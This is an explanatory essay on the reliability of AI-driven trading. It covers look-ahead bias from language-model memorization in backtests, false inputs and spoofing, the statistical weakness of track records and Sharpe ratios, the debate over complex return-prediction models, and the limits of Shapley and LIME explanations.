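A language model is trained on text up to a cutoff date. If that text includes documents from 2021, some of them will describe what share prices did in 2020. In a backtest on 2020, the model can then recall what happened next, even if every document it is given predates the simulated trade. When it does, its forecast comes from memory, whatever reasons it gives.

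In an early study of the problem, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had a training cutoff of September 2021. They asked it whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, and simulated buying the stock for a day after good news and selling it short after bad news. They then repeated the test with the names of companies and their products replaced by "Blahblahblah". If the model's memory helped, trades based on the original headlines should have earned more in the years before the cutoff. They earned less, with 25.08 basis points a day against 30.97 for the anonymized headlines in one collection, and 10.74 against 13.84 in another. Chance could fairly easily explain the first difference (p = 0.066), but less easily the second (p = 0.017).

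Glasserman and Lin concluded that what the model had learned about the companies interfered with its reading of the headlines. One headline announced that Pfizer would buy Allergan. The model rated this as bad for Allergan's shares when the headline included the company's name and good when it did not. The shares rose 6% at once, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. If the model's negative rating reflected the collapse, it drew on accurate information that was no use for a one-day trade.

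The study shows that memory did not help on balance, but the model may still have remembered a lot. The disguise was also incomplete. One altered headline still mentioned the game "Halo Infinite", which is enough to identify Microsoft.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested GPT-4o's memory by comparing its answers about dates before and after its October 2023 cutoff. When asked for the closing level of the S&P 500 on particular dates, with no other information, the model had an average error of 0.61% over 8,488 trading days before the cutoff and 16.87% over the 292 later days for which it gave an answer. When shown a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the right month and year 90% of the time for days before the cutoff and 21% for days after.

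Telling the model to ignore later data did not stop it from using that data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters after. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only six such quarters.

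Hiding names did not reliably work either. The researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from what chief executives had told investors about their results, but GPT-4o still recognised every Apple, Meta and Microsoft text and identified one from the furniture company Ethan Allen, including the quarter. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark that hides share names, dates, both or neither from trading agents, found that masking changed both how the agents traded and how they scored, so a masked backtest partly tests a different strategy.

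Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that better instructions cannot solve the problem. A fair backtest for a date t needs the forecast of a model trained only on text from before t, but the only model available was also trained on later text. Its correct forecasts may come from good reasoning or from memorized outcomes, and its wrong ones from bad reasoning or from imitating what forecasters believed at the time. Since either explanation fits each forecast, no set of forecasts reveals what the earlier model would have predicted.

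The problem affects judgments as well as forecasts. A model trained before 2008 might rate a 2007 article on housing as optimistic, while one trained on later text about the financial crisis might rate it as negative. Copying a reported profit from a document usually avoids the problem, because both models would give the same answer.

Researchers disagree about how much this memory inflates trading results. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, after the cutoff. The American technology shares they traded rose by almost the same amount in both periods, but the agents' returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the later one. When the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by deleting earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones, between 69% and 82% of the predictions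 stayed the same. The paper's introduction overstates these figures by claiming that returns collapse to "a statistical zero". The two periods may also differ in ways unrelated to memory.

A cleaner test compares models with different training cutoffs. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only text collected by then. They had the models rate 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. When each model rated headlines from the year after its cutoff, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 33.0, so hindsight apparently added about 4.7. The paper's larger figure of 26.4 basis points covers only the part of the 2024 model's ratings that differed from the earlier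 models' ratings, which should have had no predictive value if hindsight made no difference.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found less bias. They used a series of yearly models to convert headlines into lists of numbers, then used a regression fitted on earlier months to forecast the next day's returns from those numbers. From 2008 to 2023, this strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, against 4.90 with Llama 3.1, a far larger model trained on text up to December 2023. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.315), and He, Lv and colleagues call the bias modest in this application. The models did not have to give opinions about shares, which probably left less room for recall. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) used models that answer questions and estimated that at least 54% of the ability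 to predict returns from news remains without leakage.

These results are consistent if memory matters more for some questions than for others. The model's training data may have contained little about how one company's shares reacted to one headline the next day, but a great deal about how the economy or a famous share moved over several weeks. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its ranking of the shares had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance. An agent using that model in a backtest on 2022 would therefore have had much of the answer from the start.

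### False inputs in a live market

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the report was known to be false. Many observers blamed programs that trade on news automatically, though people were presumably selling too.

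A program that sold on that message could have had a sound model and an accurate timestamp. It is harder to say whether the order was reasonable, because AP is normally reliable but no other outlet had the story, which the program could have checked at the time. In Wang's benchmark, a story is confirmed if it appears in a regulatory filing, a company statement or two independent outlets. A system that waited for such confirmation would have ignored the hoax, but it would also react late to true news. To justify the sale, an operator would have to defend choosing speed over confirmation.

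Traders can also create false inputs in the order book itself. In spoofing, a trader places orders they do not intend to execute, to mislead others. Suppose the book holds bids for 1,000 shares and offers for 1,000, with T = 0.2 and V = 0.1. The imbalance is zero and the system does not buy. A spoofer then adds bids for 2,000 shares. The imbalance rises to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.541, and the system buys. The spoofer sells it the shares and cancels the bids. These readings are the same as those at 10:31:07, so an operator could not determine from the features alone whether the purchase at that time was a response to real demand.

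The AFM lists vulnerability to manipulation as one of the two main risks of the algorithms it studied, because a deliberate disturbance of the order book automatically feeds into their predictions. Many of the firms use similar features and data, so a manipulator has less to guess. The AFM based this concern on how the algorithms work and reported no cases of successful spoofing.

### True explanations of unjustified orders

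A decision affected by any of these faults can still have a true explanation. Suppose a model trained on surviving firms has learned to favour heavy debt, and the system buys shares in an indebted company. An analyst finds that the system would not have bought the shares with the debt feature removed, and correctly reports that it bought them because of the debt. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the order. But the model favours debt only because the failed firms are missing from the data, so the explanation does not justify the purchase, just as the explanation of the misplaced minus sign did not justify that order.

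A reader could easily miss this because buying shares in troubled companies is a familiar investment style, so the explanation sounds like a strategy. If the explanation mentioned a 50% overnight fall, somebody might check for a stock split. Rerunning the model would not reveal either fault.

The order may still have been reasonable on other grounds, but the operator cannot use the model's forecast as evidence of that. The model's creators cannot claim that the information they needed was unavailable, because records of failed firms existed when they trained it. A trader misled by a well-disguised spoof might be able to make that claim.

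### What audits and better databases can repair

A point-in-time database records when each figure became available and keeps the earlier versions. For the company that corrected its accounts, it returns €50 million for any date from March to November and €20 million afterwards. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a public database of this kind, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, to find the first published estimates of economic growth. A database that also keeps failed firms and records stock splits removes most of the errors described above for ordinary models.

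However, it depends on someone having recorded the times. Wang's benchmark treats a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day. This prevents look-ahead bias, but the simulated system receives some news later than a real one would have.

An audit can test directly whether future information has leaked into a backtest. Wang replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then reruns the backtest. The agent's inputs up to that day should stay the same, and any difference reveals a leak. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted. When they were set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data, so a backtest with leaks can pass a poorly designed audit.

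Checking the inputs cannot reveal what a language model has memorised. An operator can restrict tests to dates after the model's training cutoff, but that leaves little data for a new model, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small sample cannot reliably separate skill from memory. Models trained only on earlier text avoid the problem, but those of Yan and colleagues have 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. A firm that trades with a commercial model could not backtest with one of these instead, because it needs to know how its own model would have performed.

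Better records also cannot include market conditions that have not yet occurred, or show that a relationship found in past data will last until tomorrow. They do not correct false inputs either, so a point-in-time database would have stored the AP hoax with the correct timestamp and the false content intact.

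## Why profit or loss does not show whether a trade was sound

An operator who cannot explain an order, and has doubts about the data behind it, can still see how it turned out. Suppose the price rose after 10:31:07 and the firm sold its 500 shares at a profit. That one result is very weak evidence that the trade was sound, though many people would count it in the system's favour.

### What a single trade can show

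A sound order can lose money. If the model's probability of 0.541 was exactly right, the price would fail to rise in about 46 of every 100 such cases, and buying would have been just as reasonable in those cases as in the others. The program with the misplaced minus sign places unsound orders, buying after prices fall, but it can still make money because prices sometimes recover.

Suppose a skilled system wins 51% of its trades, an unskilled one wins 50%, and the operator starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 skilled and 100 unskilled systems, we would expect 51 skilled and 50 unskilled ones to win their next trade. The probability that a winner is skilled is therefore 51/101, or about 50.5%. After a loss it is 49/99, or about 49.5%, so either result changes the operator's estimate by about half a percentage point.

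A win can even be evidence against skill. Suppose the alternative to the skilled system makes €1 on 95% of its trades and loses €20 on the other 5%. Over 100 trades, it earns €95 and loses €100 on average, ending €5 down. Because it wins 95% of the time and the skilled system wins only 51%, a single win lowers the probability of skill from 50% to 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.95), or about 35%. Strategies that resemble selling insurance have this pattern, and their records look excellent until the first large loss.

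### How many trades it takes

More trades give better evidence, but separating 51% from 50% takes a lot of them. Suppose the operator wants a test that passes only 5% of unskilled systems (a one-sided 5% test) and 80% of skilled ones (80% power). A single win-or-lose result has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the two win rates differ by 0.01, so the number of trades needed is

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.5) / 0.01)² ≈ 15,500

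where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. An unskilled system should win about 7,750 of those trades and a skilled one about 7,905. The system passes if it wins more than about 7,852.

A system that trades once a second makes 15,500 trades in a little over four hours, while one that trades once a day needs more than 61 years to make as many.

The calculation assumes that trades are independent, which they rarely are. If a system buys ten technology shares in the same minute, one piece of news can determine all ten results. If trades come in groups of ten and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of trades is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 43,000. Changing markets can also raise the number. If the system has a 51% win rate only half the time and 50% otherwise, its average advantage is half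 as large, and the test requires four times as many trades, about 62,000, even if they are independent.

A long record can be good evidence about a very fast system, such as those the AFM studied, as long as the market has not changed in the meantime. But it is evidence only about the system's orders on average. A system that is right 51% of the time still places many losing orders, and its record does not show whether a particular order was sensible.

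### The error in a Sharpe ratio

Investors usually judge a track record by its Sharpe ratio, which takes account of the size of gains and losses as well as their frequency. It is only an estimate, however, and its error is large. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study that tests decision models against the market, uses a formula that Lo derived in 2002. For a record of T returns with a Sharpe ratio of SR per period, the variance of the estimate is

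(1 + SR²/2) / (T − 1)

and the standard error is the square root of that. Five years of daily returns give T = 1,260. For a strategy with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, the standard error is 0.0282 per day. Multiplying by the square root of the 252 trading days in a year gives an annual figure of about 0.45. A handy approximation is one divided by the square root of the number of years.

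By luck alone, about one unskilled strategy in twenty will have an annual Sharpe ratio above 0.74 over five years. Many real strategies have lower ratios. According to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 are common among funds that trade futures by rule, and a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before a researcher can be 99.9% confident that its performance is more than noise. The same calculation gives about 120 years for a ratio of 0.3.

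### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

These figures are for a strategy that somebody picked before seeing its results. Firms usually do the opposite, running backtests on many strategies and trading the best one. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, worked out how much this selection inflates the result. If N independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of them should show a ratio of about

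SR₀ = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard error, z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 1,000 strategies, the two z values are 3.090 and 3.376, and the expression in square brackets is 3.255. Over five years s is 0.447, so the best strategy should have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.447 × 3.255, or about 1.46.

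| Unskilled strategies tried | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio over five years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 |

Someone who sees only the winning strategy, and tests it as if no others had been tried, will calculate that luck produces such a record about once in 1,800 attempts. Yet the strategy's expected Sharpe ratio in live trading is zero. Selecting the winner is enough to cause this error, even with clean data that has no look-ahead or survivorship bias.

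The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this by comparing a strategy with SR₀ instead of with zero:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and a researcher who applies the usual 5% standard wants at least 0.95. The denominator adjusts for returns that are not normally distributed. For a strategy with a positive Sharpe ratio, negative skewness (rare large losses) and high kurtosis (frequent extreme results) both make the denominator larger, so the same record is weaker evidence. This penalizes strategies like the one that earns €1 at a time and occasionally loses €20, but only if the record includes some of the large losses.

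Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.8 over five years, with normally distributed returns. If it was the best of 10 strategies tried, its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.99 and it passes. If it was the best of 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and it fails. If it was the best of a million, the ratio is 0.20. The strategy's trades and profits are the same in all three cases. Only the number of strategies tried differs, and the record of the strategy's own trades doesn't contain that number.

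### Why the firm may not know how many it tried

A million trials is plausible. Bailey and López de Prado write that analysts can now backtest "millions (if not billions)" of strategies. A search over ten learning rates, ten network sizes and ten random seeds produces 1,000 versions of one model, and the person who starts it may think of it as a single experiment.

The people who approve a strategy often don't see the ones that failed. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* describes an investment committee that sets a minimum Sharpe ratio for new strategies, so researchers pitch only those that meet it. The committee may review one strategy without learning that fifty others failed.

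The researcher may not know the number of trials either. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes that it is hard to tell which of an analyst's looks at the data count as tests. Suppose the researcher sees in a chart that the strategy did badly in 2020 and adds a rule that stops trading when volatility is high. She has run one new backtest, but she had already used the chart to rule out many other rules. She may also have taken her features from a colleague who tested dozens of others last year, or from a published paper based on a similar search. If the firm bought the model from a vendor, the vendor's trials count too.

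Even a complete list of versions does not settle the number of trials, because the formula assumes that the strategies are independent. A thousand versions with buying thresholds from 0.5200 to 0.5210 would place almost the same orders and should count as little more than one trial. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials instead of the number of versions run. This is sensible, but the estimate requires a good deal of judgment. In the example above, the strategy would pass instead of fail if the researcher argued that her 1,000 versions amounted to 10 independent ones.

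Some researchers now keep a ledger of the trials they run. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which concerns trading strategies discovered by language models, the software records every distinct strategy that the search evaluates and uses this count in the deflated Sharpe ratio. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, the ledger listed 545 trials by the time the researchers evaluated their main strategies on 139 days of data. With that count, the luck threshold for one of those strategies was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, far above what any of the strategies achieved. The ledger grew to 1,620 trials after further exploration. A firm can keep such a ledger for new research, but it cannot reconstruct the trials behind models it already runs.

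Backtesting software adds its own error. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even if it passes every correction for multiple trials.

### When a good record stops

Live results help a firm separate real strategies from lucky ones, but a strategy that stops working was not necessarily a fluke. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 variables that published studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. They compared the returns from trading on each variable in three periods: the years covered by the original study's data, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

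Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A predictor that had earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, meaning searches that turn up accidental patterns. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. As McLean told Fortune (2012) about an earlier version of the study, that trading moves prices closer to fundamental values and makes the strategy less profitable.

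Two other results support this explanation. Returns held up better for predictors concentrated in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where competitors would find it costly to exploit the pattern. They fell most for predictors with the highest original returns, which would have attracted the most competitors. But luck could also explain the second result, since the predictors with the highest original returns had probably benefited most from it.

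Suppose a predictor earned 1% a month for ten years and now earns 0.4%. It may have been partly a coincidence from the start, or entirely real until rivals found it. Only the first possibility would count against the orders the system placed in those ten years, but the firm's profits could look the same in both cases. The 97 variables were all public, so these percentages may not apply to a trading firm's secret features. Rivals can still discover a secret feature independently, and the firm would then see the decline without ever learning the cause.

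### The market without the order

To know what the order at 10:31:07 achieved, an operator would have to compare what the market did next with what it would have done without the order, and nobody can observe the latter.

The system paid €10,007 for its 500 shares. Its order used up every offer at €20.01, which raised the lowest remaining offer to €20.02. The model had predicted a price rise, but the firm's own buying caused the entire rise that followed. If the firm values its shares at the last traded price, €20.02, they are worth €10,010, a paper profit of €3. But if the best bid is still €20.00 and the firm sells at once, it receives €10,000 and loses €7.

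Over the next minute the effects become impossible to separate, because the price record contains only their sum. If the price reaches €20.05, some of the increase may have been coming anyway, some may be a lingering effect of the order, and some may come from other programs that detected the purchase and bought too.

The effect of a system's own trades on prices can also mislead the model's creators when they refit it. If the system buys whenever imbalance is high and each purchase raises the price slightly, the new training data will show a stronger link between imbalance and rising prices than would exist without the system's trades. A backtest, by contrast, usually replays old prices as if the simulated orders had no effect on them, so it overstates what a large order would have earned.

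A firm can measure the average effect of its orders with an experiment. The system decides as usual, but the firm withholds a random half of the orders and compares the price changes that follow placed and withheld orders. Suppose prices vary by about 2 cents over the next minute and an order typically moves them by half a cent. About 250 placed orders and 250 withheld ones would be enough to detect the effect with 80% power. The experiment costs the firm the profits on the withheld trades, and it measures only the average effect. The effect of one particular order cannot be distinguished from ordinary price movements, which are about four times as large.

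### A dispute about what a model learned

A long public record does not show what a model is doing either. The best-documented example is a forecasting method whose data and design are open to everyone. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou claimed that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations produce better results. This contradicted a long-held belief among quantitative traders that very complicated models mostly pick up noise.

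Their main example forecasts the American stock market's return one month ahead from 15 predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, interest rates, inflation and last month's market return. The method multiplies the 15 values by random numbers, adds them up, and takes the sine and cosine of the sum. Repeating this 6,000 times produces 12,000 features. The method then fits a weight to each feature using only the last 12 months of returns, and invests in the market in proportion to the forecast.

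With 12,000 weights and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of weights fit the past returns perfectly. Ridgeless regression, the version of the method with no explicit penalty on large weights, picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. One feature with a weight of 1 and a hundred similar features with weights of 0.01 can give the same forecast, but the sum is 1 for the single feature and 0.01 for the hundred. As features are added, the method can spread the fit over many tiny weights, which limits how far noise in any one month can distort a new forecast. More features also give it more ways to approximate a complicated relation. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have found that error is highest when the number of parameters is about equal to the number of observations, and then falls again as the model grows.

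Kelly and colleagues found that trading performance improved with model complexity. According to a discussion at the Jacobs Levy Center (2022), the strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio even when its forecasts were terrible by the usual measure of accuracy. This is possible because a timing strategy's profit depends mainly on forecasting the right direction. If the market rises 1% and then falls 1%, forecasts of +10% and −10% have 81 times the squared error of forecasting zero, but an investor who follows them makes money both times. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reports that performance generally improved with model size in every asset class studied.

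Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money in the historical data but denies that it learned how to do so. He shows that with more features than observations, each forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns. A month gets more weight if its predictors resemble today's. With this many features, the similarity between two months is close to exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictor values. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1.

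Predictors such as the dividend ratio change slowly, so the past month most similar to the current one is usually the latest. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, and the strategy buys after the market has gone up, which traders call momentum. When the predictors fluctuate more, every past month is less similar to the current one, and the strategy takes smaller positions. The strategy does both whether or not momentum is profitable, because the similarities do not depend on the returns.

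Nagel wrote a simple rule that does the same thing. It takes the last 12 monthly returns, weights them 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the variance of the predictors. He compared the two strategies by their information ratio, which is the return not explained by the overall market, divided by the variability of that return. The simple rule scored 0.388 and the complex model 0.255. Once he controlled for the simple rule, about two-thirds of the complex model's extra return disappeared, and chance could easily explain the rest.

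He then ran two tests on altered data. In the first, he added an artificial component to the market's returns so that rises tended to precede falls. A method that learned from the returns should have stopped buying after rises, or at least stopped trading on them. The complex model kept buying after rises, and its information ratio was −0.193. In the second, he kept the real returns but randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in the predictors, which destroyed much of the information in them but preserved their persistence and volatility. The ratio fell only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.228.

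Nagel was one of several critics. Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, mentions at least six papers that challenged the findings. Buncic, for example, found that the advantage of complexity vanished if one averaged the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answer that the challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or results. According to Nagel's account of their reply, they argue that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model, so Buncic's test does not really compare simple models with complex ones. They also ran the method on artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but contained no information, and it did not reproduce the original performance. Nagel objects that these predictors had constant volatility, which removed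 the feature that made his momentum rule profitable.

He seems right that his test with reversed returns can distinguish the two accounts and theirs cannot. But his evidence mostly concerns one forecasting exercise with short training periods, and he says it does not rule out benefits from complexity elsewhere. He finds it plausible that a related method captures real patterns when it has 360 months of data on thousands of individual shares.

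The most recent direct test goes further than Nagel. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) refitted the model after centring its inputs on their averages and adding a constant term, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. From 1931 to 2020, the model with the penalty that Kelly and colleagues preferred had a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for investing in proportion to the average return of the previous 12 months and 0.51 for holding the market. After 1975, the model and the 12-month strategy both had a ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market. Once Guo and colleagues controlled for the 12-month average, the model had no statistically significant extra return in any period. When they replaced its predictors with ones from randomly chosen other times, it usually did better than with the real ones.

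A larger model can look better even when there is nothing to learn. In an idealized version of the problem, noise adds an error of σ²/(c − 1) to the forecast, where σ² is the variance of the noise and c is the number of features per observation. This error is ten times the variance of the noise at c = 1.1 and about a thousandth of it at c = 1,000. Accuracy therefore improves steadily as the model grows, but only because the forecast approaches a plain average.

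The argument has continued. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, published in October, Laguerre (2026) derives conditions under which models of this kind can beat a forecast of zero. They need a large enough penalty on their weights, and a stronger signal in the data if market relations drift. He reports that a strategy tuned this way added substantial economic value. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates how much predictability a model cannot detect in a limited sample. Kelly was still arguing for bigger models at a 2026 conference, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *AQR’s Bryan Kelly On The Virtue Of Complexity*.

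The critics do not fully agree with each other. Nagel describes the model as momentum adjusted for volatility, while Guo and colleagues describe it as the average of the last 12 months, which they say also accounts for Nagel's rule. Secrecy does not explain this disagreement, because Nagel worked from the data that Kelly and colleagues supplied for replication, and anyone can calculate the exact weight each forecast gives to each past return. The model also tended to reduce its investment before recessions. Kelly and colleagues saw this as learned behavior, while Nagel sees it as a side effect of more volatile predictors.

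Which account is correct matters to an investor, because a model that has learned to recognise dangerous conditions might adapt when markets change, while a momentum rule will keep buying after rises even in a market where rises precede falls. Nine decades of returns fit both accounts, because both predict the same trades and therefore the same profits. Nagel could tell them apart only by constructing an artificial market.

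## What explanation methods can say about a single trade

An operator can investigate what produced the purchase at 10:31:07 even if profits cannot show whether it was sound. If the model is too large to read, operators usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has made its prediction. The small three-feature model is useful for judging these methods because anyone can check their results against the formula.

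### Dividing a score among three features

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost or gain among the players who produced it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe how researchers apply it to models: the features are the players, and they share the model's score. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

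The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, where n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. You get the same result by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score when i is added.

The model can't compute a score without some value for volatility, so an absent feature needs a substitute value. One version of the method takes this value from a baseline, a reference state of the market. With a calm baseline, where all three features are zero, the score is −0.05. The order's score was 0.165, so the method divides a difference of 0.215 among the features.

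The trend adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 wherever it comes in the order. Imbalance adds 0.2 if it comes before volatility but only 0.155 if it comes after, because the interaction term (−0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.045) applies only when both are included. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so imbalance contributes an average of 0.1775. Volatility changes nothing if it comes before imbalance and lowers the score by 0.045 if it comes after, so its average contribution is −0.0225.

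With a volatile baseline, where V = 0.6 and the other features are zero, the baseline score is again −0.05, but the division is different. Adding imbalance while volatility is still 0.6 lowers the score by 0.07, while adding it after volatility has dropped to 0.1 raises the score by 0.155, so its average contribution is 0.0425. The drop in volatility adds nothing without imbalance and 0.225 with it, an average of 0.1125.

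| Baseline | Imbalance | Trend | Volatility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (all zero) | 0.1775 | 0.06 | −0.0225 | 0.215 |
| Volatile (V = 0.6, others zero) | 0.0425 | 0.06 | 0.1125 | 0.215 |
| One second earlier (I = 0.5, T = 0.2, V = 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The order is the same in every row, but the main reason for it is imbalance when the baseline is a calm, empty market and low volatility when the baseline is a volatile one. In the last row, the baseline is the market one second earlier, when we assume volatility was 0.3, just high enough to prevent a purchase. Imbalance contributed nothing relative to that baseline.

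These are all correct answers to the question "why this score and not that one?", but "that one" is different in each. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research which found that people explain events by contrasting them with something that did not happen. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that whoever wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. An operator who wants to know why the system bought at 10:31:07 and not at 10:31:06 needs the last row of the table, while someone who wants to know why it trades in calm markets and not in volatile ones needs the row above it.

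In practice, software often sets the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the baseline heavily influences the result and that a neutral one may not exist, so analysts often average over many. Averaging the calm and volatile rows gives 0.11 for imbalance, 0.06 for trend and 0.045 for volatility. These averages are less arbitrary than values from a single baseline, but harder to interpret because they combine the answers to two questions.

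The result also depends on which output the operator divides among the inputs. The system buys when the score exceeds 0.08, so an operator could divide the decision instead of the score, counting a purchase as 1 and no purchase as 0. Against the calm baseline, imbalance gets the full 1, because the system buys whenever imbalance is present and never when it is absent. Against the volatile baseline, imbalance and volatility get half each. The trend gets 0 against both baselines, although it added 0.06 to the score.

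### Features that move together

Market data make these calculations harder because many features overlap. For example, the weights on the two versions of imbalance could be 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.9 and −0.5 with almost no effect on the predictions. If both versions equal 0.5 and the baseline is zero, their contributions are 0.2 and 0 with the first pair of weights, 0.1 and 0.1 with the second, and 0.45 and −0.25 with the third. The total is 0.2 in each case, so the system places the same order.

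To calculate such contributions, the software has to run the model on inputs in which one version of imbalance is 0.5 and the other is zero. Such inputs hardly ever occur in a real market, so the model was trained on few examples of them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that an adversary can exploit such unrealistic cases to make a biased model's explanations look harmless. A firm that bought a model from a vendor and checked it only by attribution would be vulnerable to this.

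An analyst can avoid unrealistic cases by filling in absent features with the values that usually accompany the present ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this method can give credit to features the model doesn't use. If two versions of imbalance nearly always agree, each can be inferred from the other, so a version with a weight of zero still gets credit for the prediction. They tested this on a model that predicted the progression of diabetes from only three of ten available measurements. The method also gave credit to the seven unused measurements, while the baseline method gave them none.

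They also found that if every value in the case being explained is unique in the data, this method gives all the features equal contributions, whatever the model does. Finely measured market data would often meet that condition. Analysts can treat nearby values as equal, but then the contributions depend on how close values must be to count as equal. For explaining an order, the baseline method seems better despite its unrealistic cases, because a feature that the model ignores cannot have caused the order.

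Retraining a model can also change the explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. If two features are interchangeable, their order flips in half of all retrainings. The researchers surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The work is a preprint and concerns a feature's average importance over many predictions, not its contribution to one. But the pairs of weights above show how the same instability can affect the explanation of a single trade.

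Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models. This brings the rate of flips below 1%, but interchangeable features come out tied. A tie is an accurate answer for a researcher who wants to know what the data support, but it is less suitable for explaining an order, because only one of the models placed it. If that model had weights of 0.9 and −0.5, those weights produced the order, even though another training run would have given different ones.

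### A simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model with a simple one near the case of interest. The software generates thousands of variations on the market state at 10:31:07, for instance with slightly more imbalance or slightly less volatility, and uses the model to score each one. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to variations close to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

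Near the order's inputs, the small model is almost linear, with slopes of 0.31 for imbalance (0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1), 0.3 for trend and −0.45 for volatility (−0.9 × 0.5). LIME should therefore rank volatility first, as a reason against buying. Shapley values with the volatile baseline also rank it first, but as a reason for buying. Both are right, because the low volatility raised the score compared with a volatile market, while a small increase in volatility would have lowered it.

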